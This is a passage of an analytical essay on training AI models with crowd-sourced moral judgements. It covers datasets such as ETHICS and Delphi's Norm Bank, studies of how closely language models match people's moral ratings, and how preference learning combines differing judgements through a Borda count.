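This is Thurstone's approach with a slightly different curve. Here a gap of 2.2 predicts that 90 per cent will choose A.

Anyone who uses such a model to make decisions relies on three kinds of transfer. The judgements must hold for new cases, and for people other than those who gave them, or at least for the people whom the decisions affect. The model must also respond to whatever people were judging, such as harm or intent, and not to words that usually go with it. A model that responds to those words instead can still do well on ordinary cases, just as Clara and David could rank familiar crimes alike with very different weights.

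### What the crowd labelled

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) started with 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories. Crowd workers wrote 292,000 "rules of thumb" about them, for example that running a blender at 5 a.m. is rude. Workers then labelled the rules and the actions in them on 12 attributes, including how good or bad the action was, which moral foundations were relevant, and whether the action was legal where they lived.

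When the workers labelled how bad an action was, they had to report the judgement expressed in the rule, even if they disagreed with it. They also estimated what share of people would agree, so the dataset's agreement figures are guesses.

Forbes and colleagues trained several language models to write actions that fitted a given situation and set of labels, then had people check the results. GPT-2 XL scored .51 out of 1 for matching the required degree of goodness, compared with .27 for actions picked at random. For legality, both GPT-2 XL and the random actions scored .74, probably because most everyday actions are legal. The model had learned something about what people approve of, but these results don't show that it had learned what the law forbids.

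*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. In the commonsense morality examples, a narrator describes an action, and the model predicts whether it was clearly wrong. Crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote the shorter examples. Other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded those on which people disagreed. The longer examples came from a Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong, and the researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement.

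Choosing examples in this way gives a test clear answers but removes the cases that people dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore collected about 1,000 contested examples separately and measured how often a model was less certain about a random contested example than about a random clear one. Chance would give 50 per cent, and the three models they tested scored only 56 to 69 per cent.

On the clear examples, a model called RoBERTa-large got 90.4 per cent of the commonsense test right. It got 63.4 per cent on a harder version, which the researchers had filtered to remove examples that a model could solve from superficial cues. Guessing would get 50 per cent. Such filtering also tends to leave examples that models find difficult, so some drop was inevitable, but such a large drop suggests that the model had been relying partly on those cues.

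The well-being part used preference learning. Workers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved, and RoBERTa-large ordered 79.5 per cent of the test pairs correctly. But some of its scores were absurd. Winning $100,000 scored 15.2 and winning $101,101 scored 11.5, which implies that about 98 per cent of people would prefer the smaller prize. The death of everyone on Earth scored higher than a severe car accident. A model can evidently order most pairs correctly without its scores forming a sensible scale.

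### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, merged Social Chemistry, the commonsense part of ETHICS and two other datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements. They used it to train Delphi, a model that gives a short verdict on any situation a user types in. Delphi answered "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing one to please a child.

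Delphi's verdicts matched the crowd's labels on 92.8 per cent of the examples held back from training, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adds that GPT-4 reached 79.5 per cent and that GPT-3 rose to 82.8 per cent after seeing some examples. Since a few examples helped GPT-3 so much, a good part of Delphi's lead probably came from knowing what sort of answer the labels contained. Delphi reached 86.9 per cent after training on a thousandth of the examples. The rest of the training set added only about six points, so the language model underneath Delphi had probably already learned much of everyday morality.

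The held-out examples came from the same sources as the training data, and the same kinds of worker labelled them. The 92.8 per cent is therefore good evidence of transfer only to new cases similar to those in the training data.

The public tried less familiar cases, sending Delphi more than four million queries. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children and objected only at $15 billion. Visitors also easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the developers acknowledged that Delphi had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry. These failures show that Delphi's accuracy on held-out examples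 was a poor guide to its worst answers. They can't be used to estimate how often it went wrong, because visitors were looking for mistakes.

Other researchers have used Delphi to steer game-playing agents towards social norms and to help detect unsafe dialogue. Jiang and colleagues now favour combining learned judgements with explicit principles that can override the crowd's prejudices, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) still uses both the Norm Bank and ETHICS datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues designed ETHICS to measure a model's moral knowledge and thought it too small to teach a model ethics, but the Norm Bank includes about 21,000 ETHICS examples as training data.

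### How closely do models' ratings match people's?

General-purpose language models later came close to people's average ratings without special training on moral judgements. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios from five published papers with people's average ratings and found a correlation of .95. The researchers gave the model 16 other scenarios first, according to Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023). One of the researchers, Kurt Gray, helped develop the harm account of moral judgement. In a reply, *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, Long and Laskowski (2024) argue that moral psychology still needs human subjects.

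A correlation of .95 shows relative agreement, but models do much worse on absolute agreement. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two ChatGPT models with 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' ratings again correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from the human averages for 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

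Even the relative agreement can be less impressive than it looks, because the scenarios include both kind and cruel acts. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) used 30 of the scenarios and published the average ratings for each. People's averages correlated at .99 with those of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but a rater who only called each act "good" or "bad" would also have correlated at .99 with people's averages. The published averages give a correlation between people and the model of about .56 for the 14 bad acts alone and about −.09 for the 16 good acts.

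These last two figures are imprecise because there are few acts of each kind and their ratings are close together. The full set of 464 scenarios may also be more varied. Still, a model could evidently achieve a near-perfect correlation on these 30 scenarios without being very good at telling which of two bad acts is worse, as a scale of seriousness requires.

### Changing a few words

Schröder and colleagues suspected that models did well because the scenarios resembled the models' training text. They rewrote each of the 30 scenarios to change its meaning while keeping most of the words. In one, where a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", they changed the phrase to "to shave him".

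They recruited 400 Americans online and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four language models received the same instructions, including a warning that strange wording was not a mistake, along with some example ratings. One was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on about 10 million responses from people in 160 psychology experiments.

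| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Correlation between own ratings of the two wordings | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | .54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .46 | .89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | .99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | .80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | .83 | 1.25 |

People changed their ratings far more than any of the models did. GPT-4o-mini's ratings stayed on the same side of neutral for all 30 acts, while people's average rating crossed to the other side for eight, sometimes only just. For example, people's average rating was 2.60 for campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners and −1.35 when the prisoners were rightfully convicted. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were 3.86 and 3.81.

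Some of the changes altered only the harm or the intent, so they also test whether a model responds to the right properties. GPT-4o-mini responded far too little to two of these changes. When parents left their children in a hot car for two seconds instead of two hours, people's average rating rose from −3.35 to −1.87, but the model's rose only from −3.90 to −3.65. Shaving the elder instead of shaming him raised people's average from −2.94 to 0.48 and the model's from −3.90 to −3.82.

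Centaur's results are the most relevant to training on human judgements. Although it was trained on an extra 10 million human responses, it did about as well here as the Llama model it came from. Training on many human answers evidently doesn't guarantee humanlike answers to a new kind of question.

Part of the drop in the correlations may come from the new scenarios. Several are bizarre, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and people may have no settled view of them for a model to match. People probably misread some of them too. They rated helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection 1.76, clearly on the ethical side. But chance error in the human averages can't explain the drop, because roughly 190 people rated each version. The models also made some clear mistakes. GPT-4o-mini rated running the marathon course in order to win −3.90, almost the same as its rating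 for taking a shortcut.

The study is weaker evidence about current systems. All four models are well behind today's best ones, which may respond to a word like "rightfully" much more reliably. Schröder and colleagues conclude more generally that researchers have to check any model against people again whenever they give it a new kind of question.

### What models call right and what they choose

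A system that acts on moral judgements also has to turn them into decisions. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests this with crimes. In its scenarios, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Each crime has four levels of severity. The assaults range from a shove in a hallway to a beating that breaks bones, and the frauds from adding $20 to an expense claim to inflating a travel budget by $20,000.

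The researchers gave 1,296 such prompts to six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini. In a third of the prompts they asked whether it was right to report the crime, in a third whether people report it, and in a third whether the model itself would. On average, the models' answers were yes more than 90 per cent of the time for what was right and for what the model would do, but only about half the time for what people do. Yes answers were more common when the crime was more severe and less common when the offender was closer to the witness.

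One can consistently believe that people often shield their friends and that they ought not to, so the gap between the models' predictions and their own decisions need not be the inconsistency the paper takes it to be. The more useful finding is that the models' stated decisions followed their judgements of what is right rather than their predictions of what people do. But a yes to "Do you report it?" doesn't show what a model would do if it came across a fraud while handling someone's accounts. And because the models answered yes so often to the questions about rightness and decisions, those answers can't show much about whether models grade the crimes as people would.

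The researchers also examined the reasons the models gave by counting words that a dictionary links to each moral foundation. Words linked to loyalty were more common when the models predicted what people do than when they judged what is right. But this method can count a description of the case as a reason. The dictionary lists "theft" and "fraud" under fairness and "family" under loyalty, so a model that only restates that a family member committed theft scores on both. This could explain some of the rise in loyalty words as the offender's relationship to the witness got closer. It can't easily explain the difference between predictions and judgements, because the crimes and offenders were the same in both. The researchers found similar patterns when they replaced the dictionary with a trained classifier. Even so, a model's written explanation may not reflect what produced its answer.

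To compare the models with people, four members of the research team judged 80 of the cases and picked the foundations that applied. Their decisions about reporting closely matched the models' predictions of what people do, with an average rank correlation of .94. Agreement on the foundations was mixed, with a correlation of about .7 for loyalty but −.54 for care, so the models' explanations tended to stress care less in the cases where the annotators stressed it more. Four annotators are too few to represent people in general, but the result illustrates that a model can reach the same decisions as people while apparently weighing the reasons differently.

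Forbes and colleagues had earlier used their model to label 50,000 news headlines by moral foundation. Headlines from left-leaning outlets evoked more care and fairness, and those from right-leaning outlets more loyalty and sanctity, as moral foundations theorists would expect. But the strongest correlation between political leaning and a foundation was only .05, far too weak to show that the model distinguishes the foundations as people do.

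### Whose judgements do they carry?

The workers who labelled the Norm Bank were mainly educated white Americans, and Forbes and colleagues limited their study to the norms of English-speaking North America. If people elsewhere judge differently, a model trained on these labels will be wrong about their judgements, however accurately it predicts the labels.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the commonsense test to annotators in India, who matched the labels 93.9 per cent of the time. They take the remaining 6 per cent as a sign of cultural disagreement. Some of it may be, but careless mistakes would also lower the figure, and to separate the two one would need to know how often a fresh group of Americans matched the labels. The test also contained only examples on which the original raters had agreed, so the result is good evidence that judgements of uncontroversial acts carry over from one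 country to another, but it shows little about controversial ones.

Schröder and colleagues report that the correlations found by Dillion and colleagues held for both sexes and for different ages. This was to be expected, because different groups' average ratings usually correlate highly. A model that matches one group's averages will also match the others' fairly well, even if it has learned nothing about how the groups differ.

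Studies disagree on how well language models reflect different cultures. According to Schröder and colleagues, a 2025 study by Dillion's group found that GPT-4o's moral judgements aligned well with people's in various cultures, whereas Kwok and colleagues (2024) found that language models failed to reproduce cultural differences even when told whom to imitate. Both could be right if models capture only what cultures have in common. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* gives a possible example. A model that nearly always recommends reporting a brother to the police may give advice that many people would consider wrong in societies where family obligations are stronger.

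Developers could also train on judgements from several countries, but they would still have to decide whose view the model should give when countries disagree. If they pooled the labels, the countries that supplied the most would have the most influence.

### Which kinds of transfer have been shown?

It is well established that models trained on crowd judgements can predict whether most people in the labelling population would approve of new everyday acts. It is much less certain that they can grade wrongs by seriousness, as sentencing or crime statistics would require. There is some evidence that the predictions also hold for other populations when the acts are uncontroversial, but developers who use American labels elsewhere are mostly assuming that they hold for disputed acts too. These developers are also assuming that a model responds to the same properties as people do, and the rewording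 study is evidence against this for the four models it tested.

Researchers could test all three together by asking people in several countries to rate the seriousness of ordinary crimes and of crimes in which harm and intent conflict, such as a failed poisoning or negligent pollution. They would then train a model on some countries' ratings of the ordinary crimes and have it predict the other countries' ratings of the crimes in which harm and intent conflict. Accurate predictions would be much better evidence of transfer than another high correlation on a list of obviously good and bad acts.

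## What is lost when differing judgements are combined into one ranking?

A combined ranking doesn't record why people judged as they did, how strongly they felt or who disagreed with whom. It can also put two offences in an order that most raters reject. AI developers face the same problems when they train a model on human choices, because the usual training method combines those choices using a particular voting rule, whether or not the developers intended this.

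### When the grounds and the verdict conflict

Suppose an offence counts as serious only if it is both very harmful and very wrongful, and three judges consider a case of illegal dumping.

| Judge | Very harmful? | Very wrongful? | Serious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but most accept each of the two grounds for calling the offence serious, and most still deny that it is serious. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. In their example, three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. If they vote directly on liability, they can find the defendant not liable even when their majority votes on the two issues would imply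 liability.

Voting on the reasons for a decision can also produce odd results. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so every point has majority support, and voting point by point would commit them to the plan even though all three oppose it.

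Researchers who survey people about crime seriousness face a similar choice. They can ask for an overall rating, or ask about harm and wrongfulness and calculate seriousness from the averages. The two methods give the same answer if everyone judges by a weighted average with the same weights, but they may differ if people follow Warr's rule and go by whichever of harm and wrongfulness is greater. Suppose one person gives an offence 8 for harm and 2 for wrongfulness, and another gives it 2 and 8. Both judge its seriousness to be 8, but the averages for harm and wrongfulness are both 5, so a researcher who applied the rule to the averages would get 5.

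List and Pettit prove that the dilemma extends beyond majority voting. No procedure that meets a few undemanding conditions can turn every possible set of consistent individual judgements into a consistent collective one. A group therefore has to overrule its members on some question or risk contradicting itself. The judges in the dumping case could also keep their verdict and reject one of the grounds.

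The theorem covers every combination of judgements that people might hold, but some combinations produce no conflict. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proves that the conflict disappears if people's judgements have a suitable one-dimensional structure. For example, judges might differ only in how strict they are, so that whenever a lenient judge says yes, every stricter judge does too. With an odd number of judges, the majority's answers then always match those of the middle judge, which are consistent. Much of the disagreement among Gottfredson's students was probably of this kind, since some of them rated nearly every crime higher than others did. But the second and third judges in the dumping case differ in more than strictness, because each accepts a ground that the other rejects.

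The dilemma should be rare for murder or shoplifting, because nearly everyone gives the same answers about both harm and wrongfulness. It is more likely for borderline offences, and for those where some people doubt the harm and others doubt the wrongfulness.

### Agreeing on the outcome but not the reasons

One response is to stop asking for reasons. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argues that courts often do this and are often right to. People can agree that the law should protect endangered species even if one values nature for its own sake and another hopes that an obscure species will yield a medicine. In such "incompletely theorized agreements", as Sunstein calls them, people agree on the outcome, and perhaps on a narrow explanation for it, but not on fundamental principles.

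He thinks these agreements suit judges, who have to decide many cases quickly alongside colleagues with different values. They also make losing easier to accept, because the losing side loses only one case and is not told that its deepest convictions are wrong. And they leave room for the law to change as people's views change.

His main example is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members considered basing punishment on what offenders deserve. This would have required them to rank crimes by severity, but they disagreed about the ranking. Some members might also have kept insisting that the crime under discussion was worse than those already ranked, which would have pushed penalties ever higher. Basing punishment on deterrence was no easier, because nobody had evidence linking small changes in sentences to the amount of crime. The commission eventually based its guidelines mainly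 on the average sentences judges had imposed in the past.

Stephen Breyer, who served on the commission, said that anyone who asked their friends to rank all crimes would find that the lists didn't match. Individual residents of Baltimore also agreed only loosely. Averaging the commissioners' rankings would have helped less than averaging does in a large survey. If the commissioners had agreed as much as those residents did, the average ratings of two such commissions would have correlated at only about .76.

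Sunstein accepts that people can agree on a bad outcome. The commission, for example, may have copied past sentences that reflected ignorance, confusion or prejudice. An agreement without shared reasons is also hard to extend to a new case. Lawyers usually extend past decisions by analogy, but Sunstein points out that an analogy needs a reason that explains why the old case was rightly decided and also applies to the new one.

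Suppose two judges agree that armed robbery is worse than burglary, one because of the harm and the other because of the offender's intent. Their agreement doesn't settle how to rank a failed poisoning. In court, the judges would have to discuss their reasons to decide the new case, and they might find a narrow principle that both accept. An AI model trained only on their earlier verdicts would score the poisoning without this discussion. The score would depend on which features of the earlier cases the model had learned to respond to, and the judges might never have agreed that those features were the ones that mattered.

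### How preference learning combines people's choices

Rankings can conflict even when nobody gives reasons. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compare their theorem with two established results about combining preferences. Preference learning has to combine preferences because it turns many people's choices between pairs of options into one score for each option.

The standard method is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, whose formula appeared in the previous section. With *u*(*a*) for the score of option *a*, it can also be written as

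p(a, b) = e<sup>u(a)</sup> / (e<sup>u(a)</sup> + e<sup>u(b)</sup>)

The model assumes that everyone's choices come from one set of scores plus some randomness. But if people use different standards and the data don't record which one each person used, their choices depend on a hidden context.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the model then ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to each of the other options, added up over those options. (They use the average instead of the sum, which gives the same order.)

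Suppose 60 per cent of raters judge crimes by harm alone and rank negligent pollution first, armed robbery second and burglary third. The other 40 per cent care mostly about wrongfulness and rank robbery first, burglary second and pollution third.

| Offence | Share who think it worse than the pollution | Share who think it worse than the robbery | Share who think it worse than the burglary | Borda count |
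|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent pollution | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Armed robbery | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Burglary | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The robbery comes first, although 60 per cent of the raters think the pollution is worse.

This happens because of how the model fits its scores. Apart from a small penalty that keeps the scores from becoming infinite, the best fit is the one where, for every option *a*,

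Σ predicted p(a, b) = Σ actual p(a, b)

with both sums running over all the other options *b*. The model has to get each option's total right, but not each separate comparison. An option with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it also has a higher predicted total. The order of the scores must therefore match the order of the actual totals, which are the Borda counts.

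In this example, the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for the robbery, 0 for the pollution and −1.24 for the burglary. They imply that 42 per cent of people would call the pollution worse than the robbery and 78 per cent would call it worse than the burglary. The actual figure is 60 per cent in both cases. The two errors cancel out in the total, but the scores rank the robbery above the pollution, which is the wrong order by majority vote.

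The result also depends on what else is on the list. If the developers had left out burglary, the pollution would have come first, because only the 60–40 vote would have counted. The theorem assumes that raters see every pair equally often, that there are enough answers to remove chance error, and that the model can give each option any score. Showing some pairs more often than others can also change the ranking.

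### Is the Borda count a bad rule?

There is a case for following the Borda count, because everyone in the example considers the robbery grave, whereas many think the pollution is fairly minor. On the ten-point scale used earlier, the harm-only raters would give the pollution 8 and the robbery 7, and raters with David's weights would give them 4 and 7.8. Averaging the scores also puts the robbery first, with 7.3 against 6.4 for the pollution.

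The Borda count and the average can give different rankings when a minority feels strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users each lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information and 20 per cent each gain 10, showing it raises the average benefit by 1.2 points. But 80 per cent would choose to leave it out, and a model trained on users' choices would learn to do the same. In a ranking of crimes, an offence that mainly threatens a minority could be ranked too low for the same reason.

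People's choices between offences don't show how strongly they feel, and collecting more choices wouldn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the order of the average scores from comparisons alone. The order from comparisons does match the order of the averages if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every option, with some mild conditions on that pattern. Departures caused by carelessness might roughly fit this description, but those caused by two groups having different standards won't, because the groups disagree much more about some offences than about others. Ratings do record strength of feeling, but only if a 7 means much the same to everyone.

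The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their views. The raters who judge by harm could move the pollution to first place in the combined ranking by pretending to think the burglary worse than the robbery. If they all did so, the pollution would still score 1.2, but the robbery would fall to 0.8 and the burglary would rise to 1.0. The pollution would come first even if only just over a third of them did this. Paid crowd workers probably have little interest in doing so, but an organised group trying to influence a public ranking might.

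### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which a model estimates a range of possible scores for each option. One version gives each option a mean μ and a spread σ, and predicts that the share of people who choose *a* over *b* is

Φ( (μ<sub>a</sub> − μ<sub>b</sub>) / √(σ<sub>a</sub>² + σ<sub>b</sub>²) )

where Φ converts a point on the normal curve into a share. This is essentially the formula Thurstone used for his nineteen crimes, except that a language model estimates the means and spreads from the text. Like Thurstone's scale, it can misplace an offence that splits raters into two camps. A second version avoids this by giving a separate probability to each of several possible scores.

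The researchers tested both versions on a dataset that mixes two standards. In half of the data, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest chatbot response, and in the other half the less harmful one. The data given to the models didn't show which standard applied. In the version with means and spreads, differences between responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone, 77 per cent for the harmlessness data alone and 53 per cent for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data showed that the method could detect missing information.

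They then gave the models pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful response above the safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful. For each response, the cautious models used the first percentile of that response's range of scores, which is near the bottom.

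| Model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Means and spreads | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Means and spreads, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several possible scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several possible scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

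Learning a range of scores didn't help by itself. Before the researchers made their scoring cautious, both new models scored the harmful response higher more often than the standard model did. The best cautious model did so about half as often as the standard model, but its agreement with raters about helpfulness was two percentage points lower. The researchers tested only the models that score responses, so they didn't show how a chatbot trained with those scores would behave.

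Caution is harder to define for a ranking of crimes than for a chatbot's responses. Giving a response a low score makes the chatbot less likely to use it, which is sensible if some raters think the response is harmful. Scoring a disputed crime near the bottom of its range would adopt the view of whoever takes it least seriously, and scoring it near the top would adopt the harshest view. Someone would have to decide whether underrating or overrating the crime is the worse mistake. A wide range of ratings also doesn't show why people disagree. It could come from careless raters, two groups with different standards, or an ambiguous description.

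### Separate scores for groups, people or dimensions

Developers could preserve the disagreement by training a separate model for each group of raters. In the earlier example, one model would rank the pollution worst and another the robbery. But developers would need to know which groups matter and record who belongs to them, and people who judge by harm don't necessarily share an age, sex or country.

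Each group would also have fewer raters, so its results would be less reliable.

Modelling each person separately avoids having to choose groups, and it improved predictions in Higashi's 2026 study of faces and artworks, though that study did not cover crimes. But separate models only postpone the decision about whose view to follow. A chatbot could give two users different opinions about which crime is worse, but a sentencing guideline has to treat the same offence the same way whoever reads it.

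Another remedy is to ask about harm and wrongfulness separately and train a model to predict each. The developers could then see why people disagree about the pollution and the robbery, and could apply the same criteria to a failed poisoning. Keeping the standards separate helps because a model trained on one can fail on another. In the chatbot data, the model trained only on harmlessness was good at spotting harmful responses but no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

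This needs more questions, and naming the criteria may change how people judge. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it also requires a record of which standard each rater applied. Raters who interpret the same instructions differently may apply different standards without anyone knowing. Finally, to combine the scores, the developers must choose weights themselves or ask the public for them. As in the dumping case, a verdict calculated from people's views about each ground can differ from the verdict they would give directly.

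In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of research on machine learning and collective decisions, An and Du (2026) note that preference learning often amounts to a Borda count even when its designers mean to stay neutral. They list combining differing preferences and governing the objectives of AI systems among the field's open problems. Developers therefore have remedies to choose from, but none is established.

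### Public input on the rules

The public could also help write the rules a model follows, such as "treat deliberate harm as worse than accidental harm". People could inspect these rules, and could debate them before the model judged any cases.

Sunstein's work suggests a problem with this, because people can agree on a principle and still disagree about particular cases. Nearly everyone accepts that murder is wrong, for example, but people disagree about abortion. He says legislators have often created regulatory agencies by agreeing on words like "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to decide what the words require. If the public agreed that punishment should reflect both harm and blame, the developers or the model would likewise have to decide how much blame a negligent polluter deserves. Most of the disagreement would remain when the model applied the rule.

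Rules that people approve one at a time may also conflict. List and Pettit describe a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, a majority could easily vote against cutting other spending. Each vote may be reasonable, but the party couldn't easily carry out all three. A public vote on separate rules for an AI system could produce the same kind of conflict, and somebody would have to overrule one of the votes.

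### Do pairwise questions reduce bias?

All these remedies use judgements that may already be biased. Asking people to compare two items, instead of labelling each one, removes one source of disagreement. A strict rater may call most online comments toxic while a lenient rater calls very few toxic, but they may still agree on which of two comments is worse.

*Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a computer simulation with 512 items, whose true scores were known, and 100 artificial raters, who differed in how they perceived the items and how strict they were. In one method, three raters labelled each item and the majority decided. In the other, raters compared random pairs of items, and the researchers turned the results into scores with the Elo system, which is also used to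 rank chess players.

Comparisons did better when raters differed greatly in strictness. When raters differed in how they perceived the items, or when some answered at random, the two methods did about equally well with the same number of questions. Comparisons became the better method as the number of questions grew.

The researchers also gave half of the items a feature that shouldn't have affected the scores but did, such as the race of the person in a profile photo. Comparisons reproduced the raters' prejudice, but majority voting exaggerated it. To see why, suppose that prejudice leads 70 per cent of raters to give an item the wrong label. The chance that at least two out of three random raters will do so is

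0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

so the majority label is wrong more often than a single rater's would be.

The study is therefore good evidence that comparisons can avoid adding to raters' bias, but comparisons don't remove the bias raters already have. If most people think a rape is less serious because the victim was once married to the offender, they will judge it less serious in a comparison too. The simulation also relied on the researchers' model of how people compare items, and it tested comparisons against yes-or-no labels, not against averages of the 0-to-10 ratings that crime surveys often use.

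Narimanzadeh and colleagues also collected real judgements, asking crowd workers which of two Twitter conversations about climate change showed more disagreement. In these data, the number of comparisons needed for the same accuracy rose in proportion to *N* log *N*, where *N* is the number of items, so a long list doesn't require every possible pair. They had no independent measure of the right answers, so this part of the study can't show that comparisons were less biased.

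The Elo system should also rank items in nearly the same order as the Borda count when pairs are chosen at random. It predicts the results of comparisons with a formula equivalent to the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, and its scores settle roughly where each item's predicted wins match its actual wins.

### Does the group's verdict change people's judgements?

Combined judgements can also influence the people who gave them. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and others say who was at fault. In the study, 2,159 adults each judged two dilemmas and stated how confident they were. They then saw how the forum's users had divided, how certain each side had seemed, both, or neither, and judged the same dilemma again. They did not see the users' arguments.

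The table shows how often judgements weakened (the participant changed their verdict or became less confident) and how often they strengthened (the participant kept their verdict and became more confident). The figure for strengthening excludes participants who were already as confident as the scale allowed.

| Information shown | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
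| How opinion divided | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Because the researchers assigned the information at random, they can conclude that it caused the changes. Participants who saw only how opinion was divided weakened 27.3 per cent of the judgements on which they were in the minority, compared with 7.9 per cent of those on which they were in the majority. People in the majority also strengthened their judgements more often.

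Publishing a ranking could therefore make people agree more in the next survey without giving them any new reason to. It would also weaken the case for averaging, because if people copy the same mistaken majority, their errors don't cancel out, even in a large sample. The same concern applies to the longer examples in ETHICS, which come from this forum, where users can read earlier comments before giving a verdict. Agreement of 95 per cent among 100 of these users is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 100 people who answered separately.

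Chen and colleagues stress that their results don't show whether the revised judgements were better. Someone who learns that most people disagree with them may rethink a careless answer or abandon a sound one. Participants were also less likely to waver when people on their own side seemed certain, which could help preserve a minority view, whether well-founded or mistaken. The study measured only immediate reactions to everyday disputes, mostly among English speakers, so the effect on judgements of crime could be smaller or fade quickly. Researchers can still easily guard against this influence by recording each person's judgement before showing them anyone else's.
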